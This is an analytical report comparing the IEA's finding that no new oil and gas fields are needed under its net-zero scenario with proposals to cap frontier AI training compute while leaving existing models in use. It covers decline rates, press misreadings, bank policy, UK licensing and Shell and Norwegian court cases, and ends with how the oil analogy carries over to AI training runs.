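# Drawing a line between new frontier AI training and the use of existing AI

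## The question and the terms it needs

In May 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its 30 member countries on energy, published *Net Zero by 2050*, a plan for cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by that year. Its central scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050 (NZE), works backwards from that goal and is not a forecast. In this scenario, nobody approves new oil or gas fields for development beyond the projects already committed as of 2021. Existing fields keep producing, and their output falls as they age. The scenario gave campaigners who wanted to limit the production of fossil fuels, and not only their consumption, an official source for a boundary between new and existing fields.

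Some researchers who fear the next generations of artificial intelligence have proposed a boundary of much the same shape. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the clearest version. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, would ban training runs above a fixed size and leave people free to use the AI they already have. Put side by side, the two lines are:

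- Oil and gas: no new fields, existing fields run down.
- AI: no larger training runs, existing models stay in use.

A line against new oil fields and a line against new frontier AI training both forbid a future act and leave present activity mostly alone, which is a good part of their appeal. It is harder to say whether the AI line could gain the authority that the oil line gained, because that depends on what a new field and a new training run are.

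### What approving an oil field commits

Johan Castberg is an oil field in the Barents Sea off northern Norway. The first discovery there dates from 2011, and Norway's parliament approved the development in June 2018. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, then expected to spend 49 billion kroner and pump the first oil in 2022 (*Johan Castberg PDO approved*). Production began on 31 March 2025. Equinor (2025) then put the cost at 86 billion kroner in 2024 money and expected the field to produce 450 to 650 million barrels over 30 years.

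The timetable is fairly typical. The IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) gives an average of almost 20 years from exploration licence to first production for recent conventional projects. It takes about five years to find the field, eight to appraise and approve it, and six to build. Many fields have shorter lives than Castberg. *Zeroing In*, a guide for financiers from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), gives the common span as 15 or 20 years or more.

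Approval matters so much because a company's interests change afterwards. Before construction, an oil field is one investment prospect among several. *No new fossil fuel projects* (Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye, 2024) points out that once a company has sunk its capital, it does best to keep pumping for as long as the oil sells for more than the running cost, even if it will never recover what it spent. At Castberg, Equinor expected to earn its money back in under two years, which leaves some 28 years in which stopping would mean giving up nearly pure income. *Carbon lock-in from fossil fuel supply infrastructure* (Lazarus, Erickson and Tempest, 2015) uses "carbon lock-in" to describe how certain investments, once made, make it harder to leave a high-carbon path. It proposes gauging the strength of lock-in by the capital invested and the expected profits.

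Castberg also shows that the oil line is drawn at approval, so "existing" fields include some that are still unfinished. In 2021 the field had not yet produced any oil, but it counted as committed and was permitted because parliament had approved it three years earlier.

### What a training run leaves behind

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually broadest stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of data, mostly text cut into word fragments called tokens. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the weights. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process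 strengthens whatever earned a high score. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. An existing model is one whose training was complete when a limit on training took effect.

Training leaves the developer with a file containing the model's weights. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Answering a question uses electricity and chip time but does not change the file. Copies cost almost nothing, and ordinary training already leaves them in many places, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints as they go. Barnett,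 who is also an author of the draft treaty, concludes that no state could currently prove to another that it had deleted a model.

The technical reason for drawing the line at training is that a ban on large training runs has to cover only a limited number of big, expensive clusters, while a ban on use would have to cover every small cluster that could hold a copy of a model.

The boundary between training and use is not clean, however. Post-training is training, yet developers apply it to existing models and often make them much more useful. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would grandfather existing models, meaning it would exempt them from the new rule. People could keep using models larger than the limit and could post-train them further, up to a separate, lower ceiling. Some models also do better when they run for longer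 on a problem, so capability can rise through inference without new training. A similar difficulty arises with oil. Companies drill extra wells in old fields to slow their decline, and by the IEA's 2025 count about two-thirds of recently approved conventional projects were expansions of existing fields. Green and colleagues would class such expansions as forbidden.

### Counting the compute

A limit on the size of training runs needs a unit. The usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. (FLOP per second is a different thing, a measure of how fast hardware works.) For pre-training, the standard estimate is

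C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction about one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, and for these N counts the active parameters, the ones that do work on a given token.

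Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

MIRI estimates that two openly downloadable models from 2025 used similar amounts of compute, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The draft treaty limits new runs to 10^24, so the example run would be six times the limit. MIRI also calculates that 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would take 730 days to reach 10^24. At that speed, they would need twelve years to complete the example run, while 10,000 H100s would need a week.

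Inference takes less compute per token than training because there is nothing to correct. It needs about 2N operations per token, or 2 × 10^11 in the example, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The model could write 30 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as pre-training.

The formula is a rough guide. It leaves out post-training and inference, and specialists still disagree over what a full count should include. It also doesn't account for the quality of data or methods, so two runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability. For that reason, MIRI would ideally prefer a capability threshold, which applies at a certain level of tested ability, to a compute threshold, which applies at a certain amount of training compute. However, a developer can estimate compute before a run begins but can't test a model's ability until the model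 exists.

### Four questions for an AI line

The oil line had four things going for it, and each of them turns into a question about AI.

1. Is there a goal that governments already share? The IEA started from the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and by 2021 the countries that had pledged net zero accounted for around 70% of global carbon dioxide emissions.
2. Has anyone shown that the existing stock is enough to meet needs on the way to that goal? For oil, the IEA's scenario did this.
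3. Is there an act to stop that outsiders can count? Governments issue licences and approve fields through public procedures, and an oil platform is hard to hide.
4. Does the finding come from an author whom opponents cannot easily wave away? The IEA works for reliable and affordable energy, and its members include the United States, Canada and Norway, all large oil producers.

This fourfold test is this report's own analysis, not the IEA's, and an AI line might conceivably succeed without passing every part of it. The closest earlier argument comes from Green and colleagues, who reason that existing fossil fuel projects can meet demand in nearly all credible 1.5°C scenarios and that governments find it easier to refuse new projects than to close old ones, so new projects should stop. They add that a simple demand to stop something spreads more readily than a distant target, and that journalists,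 campaigners and other states can check whether a government has complied.

The question of whether existing AI is enough needs careful wording, because people have often misreported the answer to the same question about oil. *IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'* (Evans, 2025) contrasts press reports that new development "must stop" with the agency's conclusion that the world would need no new fields if demand fell as fast as the scenario requires. In the 2021 pathway, oil demand drops by 75% by 2050. Anyone who calls existing AI sufficient has to say what it is sufficient for, and whether demand would have to fall.

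A temperature limit converts, with some uncertainty, into a quantity of carbon dioxide and then into barrels of oil, but no such conversion exists for AI. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system, and it chose a low ceiling for that reason. MIRI's standing also differs from the IEA's. Its researchers want a halt and believe that superintelligence could end in human extinction. They may be right, but a government that doubts them has no equivalent of the IEA to consult about the line they propose.

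Green and colleagues argue that new projects are easier to stop than old ones, because companies and unions fight harder for sunk capital and present jobs than for hypothetical ones, and because foreign investors can often sue over lost profits from existing projects. This argument applies only partly to AI. The sunk capital is mainly chips and data centres, which can run old models as well as train new ones, so a training limit would not leave them idle. But Barnett observes that investors are building those data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep rising. A limit on future training would therefore reduce the value of assets that companies own today, and they would probably lobby against it.

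### Earlier comparisons, and where this one fails

People looking for a model for AI rules more often turn to nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases the comparison on the physical nature of frontier training. It finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one, with one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods. The comparison helps with frontier training, which can be counted, but does little to answer whether the world could manage with the models it has.

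Others have also compared AI risk with climate change. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* finds encouragement in the long series of climate summits and treaties. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner draws five lessons for AI safety, one of which applies to any attempt to draw a line. The 1.5°C figure focused attention and gave advocates a target to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that all was not lost. Neither piece discusses limits on supply, and this report's comparison between the no-new-fields line and a limit on AI training seems to be new.

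The comparison with oil has serious weaknesses. One barrel of oil is much like another, so buyers have no reason to prefer oil from a new field, and whether existing fields are enough depends on how much they can produce. Burning oil uses it up, and output from conventional oil fields past their peak falls by an average of 5.6% a year. Using an AI model does not deplete it, and the world can run as many copies as it has chips for. Whether existing models are enough therefore depends on their quality, which is what users care about. A programmer may have every reason to prefer a new model, and may find last year's hardly worth using once rivals have something better.

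The oil and AI lines also differ in how they limit harm. Every barrel of oil warms the planet, whether it comes from an old field or a new one, and the oil line works as climate policy because production from existing fields declines. The AI line does not reduce the use of existing models. Its supporters accept this because they think the catastrophic danger comes from models more capable than today's, and Barnett makes permission to run existing systems conditional on that judgement. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, a limit on training would have come too late, and governments would have to monitor inference as well.

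Finally, a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year, whereas better geology does not enlarge an oil reservoir. The cause is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets a smaller training run match an older, larger one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore restrict some AI research, though the oil line never required limits on geological research.

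## How energy scenarios produced the finding that no new fields are needed

The IEA fixed the climate goal, worked out how quickly the world would have to cut its oil and gas use to meet it, and compared the remaining demand with what existing and approved fields were projected to produce. Those fields produced enough, so the scenario includes no new ones. The IEA did not reach this finding by asking whether oil companies ought to stop exploring. Most disputes about it since 2021 have been about the scenario's demand figures.

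### Falling demand and ageing fields

The 75% fall in oil demand in the 2021 scenario takes the world from around 90 million barrels a day (mb/d) in 2020 to 24 in 2050. The IEA's *Corrigendum* (2021) to *Net Zero by 2050* attributes it to an unwavering policy focus on climate change. A constant yearly fall, g, that removes three-quarters of demand in 30 years has to satisfy

(1 − g)^30 = 0.25

which gives g ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5% a year.

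Supply falls too, because a field loses pressure as companies empty it. The rate depends on how much they keep investing. Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, reports the two rates the IEA used in 2021. If all investment in producing fields stopped, oil output would drop by 8% a year. If companies kept investing in those fields, for example by drilling extra wells or pumping in water to push the oil out, it would drop by 4.5% a year. Demand falls at about this slower rate, which is the main reason for the finding that no new fields are needed.

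A small change in the demand figure breaks the match. Suppose demand and output both start at 90 mb/d and existing fields decline by 4.5% a year. After 30 years, the gap left for new fields is

90 × [(1 − g)^30 − (1 − 0.045)^30]

and it grows quickly as g shrinks:

| Yearly fall in demand | Demand after 30 years (mb/d) | Output of existing fields (mb/d) | Gap for new fields (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
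| 4.5% | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 3% | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| 2% | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| 1% | 67 | 23 | 44 |
| 0% | 90 | 23 | 67 |

If demand fell by 2% a year for three decades, which would be a large achievement, the world would still be short by more oil than the United States now produces. With no investment at all, output from existing fields would fall by 8% a year, to about 7 mb/d by 2050, less than a third of what even the net zero scenario requires. Companies in that scenario therefore keep investing in existing fields for decades.

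Constant rates also hide a shortfall in 2030. In the scenario, demand falls by only about 2.2% a year to 72 mb/d in 2030, and then by about 5.3% a year until 2050. Fields that declined by 4.5% a year from 90 mb/d would produce only 57 mb/d by 2030, 15 mb/d less than demand. Producers could restore output they had cut during the pandemic, and approved but unfinished fields like Johan Castberg were due to start, which could fill the gap. The exemption for committed projects therefore helped supply meet demand in the scenario, as well as being a concession to the projects' owners.

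Gas supply depended even more on committed projects. Gas use falls by 55% over the 30 years, about 2.6% a year, but by only 5% before 2030. Output from gas fields declines faster than that, so projects under development had to make up the difference. Natural Gas World quoted the IEA as explicitly exempting those projects.

### The same comparison with 2025 figures

The IEA set out the supply side much more fully in its September 2025 report on decline rates, which draws on the production records of around 15,000 fields. It estimates that if all investment had stopped at the end of 2025, world oil output would fall by about 8% a year and reach 42 mb/d in 2035. The IEA had to estimate this decline because owners almost never stop spending on a field that still produces. Its modellers took the declines they could observe and subtracted the effect of investment, region by region.

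They then added back the output companies would get from conventional fields they already have or have approved. Conventional oil and gas flow freely through the rock, while companies have to fracture the rock to release shale oil and gas. The table gives gas in billion cubic metres a year (bcm).

| In 2035 | Oil (mb/d) | Gas (bcm) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no further investment | 42 | 1,600 |
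| Investment in fields past their peak | +10 | +500 |
| Fields still building up to their peak | +5 | +70 |
| Approved fields not yet producing | +7 | +410 |
| Total | 64 | about 2,600 |
| Demand in the NZE scenario | 55 | 2,250 |

Oil supply would exceed demand by 9 mb/d in 2035. Demand has to fall by more than 5% a year to get from about 100 mb/d in 2024 to 55 in 2035, while supply, by this estimate, falls by about 4% a year. If demand fell by less than 4% a year, there would be no surplus in 2035.

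Because of the surplus, the IEA also expects several of the more expensive projects to close before the end of their working lives, removing around 8 mb/d of oil and 250 bcm of gas by 2050. When campaigners summarize the line as letting existing fields run down, they leave out the owners of these projects, who would lose money they had expected to earn.

The table leaves out new shale wells. An American company can go from approval to production in as little as three months, and a shale well typically produces around 80% of its oil and gas within two years. If companies kept investing in shale and other unconventional sources, those sources would add 18 mb/d in 2035, for a total of 82 mb/d. Output from everything existing or approved would then fall by only about 3% a year, to 51 mb/d in 2050.

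Whether a new shale well counts as a new field is partly a matter of judgment. The IEA observes that each well drains its own small area of rock, as a new development would, but also that wells sit close together and share equipment, so drilling another one resembles maintaining an existing field.

### Outside checks on the result

Green and colleagues acknowledge that one scenario from one agency is a limited guide for policy, so they tested whether the result was peculiar to the IEA. They took 26 scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had assessed for its sixth report. All of them hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. For each, they compared demand for oil and gas with forecast output from fields in production or under development, and found that those fields were enough to meet demand.

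Green and colleagues also looked at power stations, which the IEA's finding on fields does not cover. The world has far more coal-fired capacity than these scenarios can use. Gas-fired plants already built or under construction meet demand in most of them, with small shortfalls in India and sub-Saharan Africa. In response to these shortfalls, Green and colleagues argue that gas can no longer compete with renewables on price in India, and that African governments have good reasons to avoid plants that could lose their value early. The argument about India rests on market prices, but the one about Africa is a judgement about what is good for other governments, some of which may disagree.

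IISD makes a bolder claim, that the conclusion follows from the arithmetic of 1.5°C and does not depend on the IEA's modelling choices. By its figures, output from conventional fields declines by about 4% a year even with investment, and a 1.5°C limit requires oil and gas use to fall by 3% to 5% a year. The claim is nearly right, but if demand fell by only 3% a year while output fell by 4%, supply would be about 10 mb/d short of demand after 30 years, before counting approved projects. A modeller who assumes demand falls that slowly could still include a few new fields.

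How gradually oil use can fall depends largely on carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide back out of the air. The more removal a modeller assumes for later in the century, the more oil people can burn now. Green and colleagues dropped scenarios that exceed the IPCC's limits on feasible and sustainable removal, and IISD excludes those that need an implausible amount. Both choices are reasonable, because nobody has shown that removal works at anything close to the necessary scale. But the claim that nearly all credible scenarios agree depends partly on these exclusions, so it won't persuade someone with more faith in the technology.

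The IEA's assumptions about carbon capture may be too generous. The NZE scenario assumes 800 average-sized plants will be capturing carbon dioxide by 2030, but 30 years of attempts had produced only 27 commercial-scale plants by IISD's count. If the 800 plants aren't running by then, oil and gas use has to fall even faster, and some existing fields have to close early.

These checks are also less independent of one another than they look. Green and colleagues took their oil and gas forecasts from the consultancy Rystad Energy's UCube database, which the IEA also used for its 2025 report. Olivier Bois von Kursk, one of Green's co-authors, had earlier written a study of 1.5°C scenarios for IISD. None of this suggests that anyone miscalculated, but an error in Rystad's field records could affect several of the studies that seem to confirm each other.

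The studies above compare yearly production with yearly demand. Another test is to compare everything that existing projects would ever emit with the carbon budget, which is the total the world can still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, finds in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) that existing oil, gas and coal projects would emit nearly seven times that budget. The figure includes coal, so it is not directly comparable with the IEA's surplus of oil. Still, by this test existing fields are far more than enough, and meeting the 1.5°C goal would require much more than stopping new ones.

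### How the wording changed

The IEA was describing a model when it wrote in 2021 that, beyond projects already committed, "there are no new oil and gas fields approved for development in our pathway". A commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE) quotes a blunter line from the same plan, which sees "no need for investment in new fossil fuel supply", although the passage on oil immediately goes on to mention continued investment in existing sources.

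In September 2023 the IEA updated the plan and changed the phrase to "no new long-lead-time upstream oil and gas projects". (Upstream means finding and extracting.) S&P Global (2023) judged that the IEA had "marginally softened" its stance. The *Western Standard*, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the IEA still wanted investment in some existing and approved projects, and that it warned governments had to time the shift so that clean energy grew as fossil fuel investment shrank, to avoid damaging jumps in price.

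The 2025 decline-rates report, which appeared while the Trump administration was attacking the agency, narrowed the phrase again. The IEA concluded that if demand falls as the scenario requires, "in aggregate, no new long lead-time conventional upstream projects" would need approval. The word "conventional" excludes shale, and "in aggregate" limits the claim to the world's total, so a particular country might still not have enough.

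Two months later, the agency published the 2025 edition of its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, read it as confirming that the world needs no new long-lead projects. Oil Change International's *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* and IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* both returned to the simpler phrase "no new fields".

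The difference between "no new fields" and "no new long lead-time conventional projects" may be starting to matter. Oil Change International puts the fall in oil and gas demand in that edition's scenario at around 35% by 2035, and Climate Analytics puts the fall in gas demand at 40%. That leaves demand at roughly 65% of today's for the two fuels together and 60% for gas. By the September figures, existing and approved conventional projects would supply about 64% of today's oil and 60% of today's gas. On these rough percentages, the earlier surplus has almost disappeared, and the scenario may need some new shale drilling to meet demand. A campaigner who uses the first phrase and an economist who uses the second would then be making different claims about shale drilling in Texas.

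The *World Energy Outlook 2026* came out in November 2026, during an oil and gas crisis around the Strait of Hormuz. *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the new edition keeps the NZE scenario, with 1.5°C in 2100 still the goal. But warming in the scenario now peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades. The peak was 1.65°C in the previous edition, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. Keeping the scenario does not necessarily mean repeating the finding about fields, so anyone who wants to quote the IEA on new fields is safer using the 2025 wording.

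### "Not needed" and "must stop"

Much of the press reported the finding as an instruction. World Oil ran the headline *IEA says ending new oil and gas exploration today is the only viable climate path* above an article that quotes the IEA's milder sentence about "our pathway". The trade site AOG Digital reported that new fossil fuel investments "must stop" if the world wanted to meet its 2050 target. On the day the decline-rates report appeared, Dareen (2025), in *Brownfield Output Decline Accelerates, says IEA*, still summarised the 2021 plan as saying there should be no investment in new projects if the world was serious about its climate targets.

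These versions keep the climate goal as a condition but leave out the order of events. In the scenario, governments push clean energy hard, people buy electric cars and heat pumps, and demand for oil collapses. The price falls to about $25 a barrel by 2050, so even low-cost producers would struggle to justify a new field, and no ban is needed. If governments banned new fields while people kept buying as much oil as before, there would be shortages and high prices, and the NZE scenario does not describe that world. Campaigners who cite the finding in support of a ban are using a result about the effects of falling demand to argue for limits on supply. Their argument may well be right, but it needs its own evidence.

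The finding that no new fields are needed also doesn't rule out every new field. A government could approve one and close an older field of the same size on the same day, leaving total output and the fit with 1.5°C unchanged. Green and colleagues accept that this would work in theory, but reject it because closing existing projects is harder than refusing new ones. That is a good reason, but it comes from political economy and can't be derived from the IEA's comparison of supply with demand.

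### The objection about shortages

Oil producers disliked the finding from the start. Saudi Arabia's energy minister compared the 2021 plan to the film *La La Land* (S&P Global, 2021). The more serious complaint is that companies might believe the IEA and stop investing while demand stays the same. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* argues that rising demand and declining fields require much more investment than companies now plan, and that too little investment risks shortages, unstable prices and dependence on a few exporters.

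OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, complained in a statement that the IEA had listed several causes of weak investment without mentioning the IEA's own advocacy of the net zero scenario. *A Cautionary Tale* (Frontier Africa Reports, 2025) reprinted the statement.

The IEA's figures lend the objection some support. If the world kept using as much oil as it does today, new conventional projects would have to supply about 47 mb/d by 2050, close to half of current output. A mistake would also take a long time to correct. Companies could bring some already discovered fields into production within three to five years of a final investment decision, but an exploration licence issued today would probably lead to no production before the 2040s.

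The remaining oil would also come from fewer places. Fields past their peak decline by 1.8% a year in the Middle East and by 9.7% in Europe. With no investment anywhere, OPEC and Russia's share of world oil production would rise from 43% to more than 65% by 2050. A ban on new fields alone would raise their share by less, because companies could still invest in old fields.

On the day the decline-rates report came out, Oil Change International (2025) replied that the finding about new fields remained true. This was arithmetically correct, because the same agency calculated both numbers for the same fields, using flat demand for the 47 mb/d and collapsing demand for the surplus of 9. Critics who see a reversal, such as the National Center for Energy Analytics in *The International Energy Agency Acknowledges the Need for More Oil and Gas*, have to read the 2021 plan as a call for an immediate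 end to new projects, which is also how the headlines presented it.

Because of the long lead times, a licence granted now can't relieve a shortage in the 2030s. If governments meet their climate goal, its oil will reach a much smaller market, since oil and gas demand falls 55% by 2040 in the 2025 scenario. Whoever grants the licence is betting that governments will miss the goal, while whoever refuses it is betting that they will meet it or that something else will fill the gap.

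A scenario can establish that existing and approved fields would be enough for a world that cuts its oil use by about 5% a year, but not whether the world will make those cuts, so it cannot settle that bet. The finding is still useful, and few people had heard it from an official source before 2021. So far the world has not made the cuts. The 2021 pathway started from about 90 mb/d in a pandemic year and declined from there, but by 2024 the world was using about 100 mb/d. Evans puts the current course at 2.4°C of warming or more, and *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports that four of the five futures in the latest *Outlook* show only incremental cuts in demand for fossil fuels.

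An equivalent scenario for AI would have to assume a path for demand as well, and critics would go straight for that assumption.

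## What the finding changed in campaigns, finance and courts

Critics soon attacked the IEA's demand assumptions, but campaigners used the finding the day it appeared. On 18 May 2021, Trout (2021) wrote in *IEA's first 1.5°C model closes the door on new fossil fuel extraction*, on Oil Change International's website, that the oil and gas industry had lost "a powerful shield". For years, companies and governments had defended new pipelines and Arctic drilling by citing IEA scenarios, none of which fully matched the 1.5°C goal. Trout expected this defence to become harder for Shell and Total, and named JPMorgan Chase and Citi as banks with a new minimum standard to meet.

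Oil Change International had argued since 2016 that fields and mines already operating or under construction held enough fuel to take the world well past 1.5°C. The finding was therefore not new to campaigners, but it now came from an author whom oil ministries were used to quoting. Trout disputed some of the modelling, including its reliance on carbon capture, but correcting that would leave even less room for new fields.

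The finding was soon restated in stronger terms. That October, Oil Change International's *In major shift, IEA World Energy Outlook mainstreams 1.5°C pathway* (2021) described a "policy conclusion" that no new extraction projects should be approved, whereas the IEA had written that there are none in its pathway. Researchers later did something similar. Green and colleagues wrote in their *Science* article that the result follows from the vast majority of major credible 1.5°C scenarios, but in a summary for IISD's readers they found no room for new fields in any credible scenario.

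### Banks

A new field costs billions before it earns anything, so campaigners took the finding to banks. In December 2022, after 18 months of this pressure, HSBC announced that it would stop financing new oil and gas fields, though it would still lend to the companies that develop them. The finding likely had some influence, given the timing and that HSBC drew the same line between new and existing fields as the IEA.

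Any effect on drilling is much harder to see. An oil company can fund a new field with a general loan, a loan from another bank or its own profits. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a tally by campaigners, puts the money that the world's 65 biggest banks committed to the fossil fuel industry at $8.7 trillion over ten years, or about $13 billion per bank per year. This total can't show whether the finding changed anything, because it combines years before and after 2021 and covers old fields as well as new ones.

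### British licences

The British government was an obvious target because it had helped commission the IEA's plan and was about to host that year's UN climate summit. Trout reported that on the day of publication, Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, challenged the government over its support for fossil fuels. By October, Oil Change International was asking whether the government would stop Cambo, a proposed North Sea oil field.

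Policy changed after Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised to issue no new licences to explore new fields and not to revoke existing ones. The resemblance between this policy and the IEA's finding is weak evidence that one led to the other. The manifesto's stated reasons were that new licences would not lower bills or make the country's energy secure, and would worsen the climate crisis. None of these reasons depends on the IEA's calculation, although the calculation may have made the promise easier to defend.

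Labour also drew its line at a different stage from the IEA, at the exploration licence instead of approval for development. Rosebank, a large undeveloped field, falls between the two. Its owners already hold a licence, so the manifesto promise doesn't cover it, but nobody had approved its development by 2021, so the IEA's pathway excludes it. In November 2026 the government was about to decide on Rosebank, according to a campaigner quoted in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026). An AI rule would likewise have to specify whether a training run is new if a company has planned it, raised the money and bought the chips, but hasn't started it.

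### Shell in the Dutch courts

The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the Netherlands to make it cut its emissions. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) dates the first judgment to 26 May 2021, when the District Court of The Hague ordered a net cut of 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. There is little reason to link the order to the IEA's plan, published eight days earlier. Judges do not hear and decide a case of this size in eight days, and the order covered Shell's total emissions without singling out new fields.

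The claimants in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024) used the finding in their case before the Hague Court of Appeal. According to the judgment, they cited reports by the IEA and the UN Environment Programme to argue that climate scientists agree large investments in new fields are neither necessary nor desirable if warming is to stay well below 2°C. The IEA's model covered only whether the investments were necessary, and the claimants added the claim about desirability. The judgment also quotes a UN expert group as saying that the IEA had stated that new fossil fuel supply is "incompatible" with the path to net zero. The judges were therefore given a stronger version of the finding than the IEA's own sentence, which was about its own pathway.

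Shell expected to invest about $100 billion in oil and gas production between 2023 and 2030, more than half of it in fields that were not yet producing. The court thought it plausible that the Paris climate goals would require limits on supply as well as on demand. It added that Shell's plans for new fields "may be at odds" with the company's duty of care. It did not decide whether they were, because the claimants had instead asked for an emissions cut of 45%, 35% or 25%. A finding about the world's need for new fields can't be turned into a percentage cut for one company, and the court held that the point about new fields could not by itself justify any part of the claim.

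Carbon lock-in seems to have mattered to the judges at least as much as the IEA did. They explained that once investors have paid for a field and its pipelines, low running costs let fossil fuels undercut cleaner alternatives. Shell did not dispute that this could happen.

Shell won the appeal. The court confirmed that the company has a duty to reduce its emissions but would not set a percentage. One reason, highlighted in Greenberg Traurig's *Shell wins appeal in Dutch climate ruling* (2024), was that competitors could fill the gap if Shell sold less oil and gas extracted by others. This objection to limiting trade has less force against a demand to leave a field undeveloped, because the field's oil never reaches the market, although other producers might replace some of it.

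Dolmans and Wildner (2024), in *Milieudefensie v Shell*, call the court's remark on new fields an important *obiter dictum*, a comment on which the decision did not depend. Milieudefensie saw the ruling as a solid basis for new lawsuits and soon prepared one. AFP's *Dutch climate group launches new case against Shell* (May 2025) reported that the group now wanted to stop Shell investing in new oil and gas fields. According to Curation Corp's *Dutch climate group plans to sue Shell again over new extractive projects*, Milieudefensie seeks a total ban on new developments, not just emissions targets. The first case was still before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026).

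Of all these cases, this one shows the finding's influence most clearly. The claimants presented the finding to the court, the court commented on new fields, and the claimants then built their next case around new fields, but this has not yet stopped a new field.

### Norway's three fields

Campaigners have had more success with a different argument, that governments must consider the emissions from burning a field's oil and gas before approving it. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court declared invalid the approvals of three North Sea fields, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil. Drugmand reports that the government had failed to consider emissions from oil and gas burned abroad, and must now reassess the permits. Curation Corp notes that a Scottish court had overturned the approval of Shell's Jackdaw gas field for much the same reason. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*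 (Green, 2026) assesses the Norwegian ruling against the aim of open and accountable environmental decisions, and finds both advances and setbacks.

The courts ruled this way because officials had left out most of the emissions, which is a fault whether or not the world needs the oil. The IEA therefore doesn't deserve credit for the rulings, and a ministry can still approve the field again if it counts the emissions properly.

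The Norwegian case also shows how quickly a new field becomes an existing one. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth Norway sued in 2023. By the time they won, Breidablikk and Tyrving were producing and Yggdrasil was due to start the following year. The ruling does not require any of the three fields to shut down.

### Why new projects are easier to stop

Green and colleagues built their case for a "No New Fossil" norm on this difference between new and existing projects. Their point about sunk capital comes down to two decisions. Let R be the revenue a company expects from a field, K the cost of building it and O the cost of running it. The company builds the field if

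R > K + O

but once it has spent K, it keeps pumping as long as

R > O

A carbon tax or a fall in the oil price that would have stopped an oil field from being developed may be far too small to close it.

Companies and unions fight hardest for what they already have, and foreign investors can sue over it. People who live near a working field often tolerate it, especially if it brings in money, while a proposed field can unite opponents with different concerns, such as the climate, local pollution or health. Legislators find it easier to be strict with newcomers, and a government is free to refuse a new project.

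The rest of the argument is about how norms, the standards of behaviour that others expect, spread. Green and colleagues point to the slave trade and nuclear testing, which campaigners helped to make taboo with simple demands to stop. A leader who promises to refuse new fossil fuel projects has to act at once, and outsiders can check whether the leader has kept the promise. Leaders who promise net zero by 2050 will have left office long before that deadline. Governments that join early can put pressure on those that hold out. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members agree to stop issuing licences, is meant to work this way.

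The account is persuasive, but it synthesises earlier research and does not count how often campaigns have stopped new projects compared with existing ones. Green and Pye, who co-wrote it, have also given expert testimony for an environmental group in litigation against a fossil fuel company. That does not make them wrong, but an oil ministry would cite it as evidence of bias.

### Would a training run be as easy to stop?

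Only some of these reasons survive the move to AI. Sunk capital is the most awkward. An oil company that has not built a field has not yet spent K. A developer planning a training run has often bought the chips already, and can use them to train a new model or to answer users' questions with an old one. It will train if

V > E + F

where V is the expected value of the new model, E the cost of electricity and staff, and F what the chips would have earned from inference in the same time. The price of the chips appears nowhere, because the developer has spent that money either way. In this respect a proposed training run is more like an existing oil field than a new one.

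F makes a limit easier to accept than the closure of an oil field. If users want a lot of inference, F is large and the owner loses relatively little.

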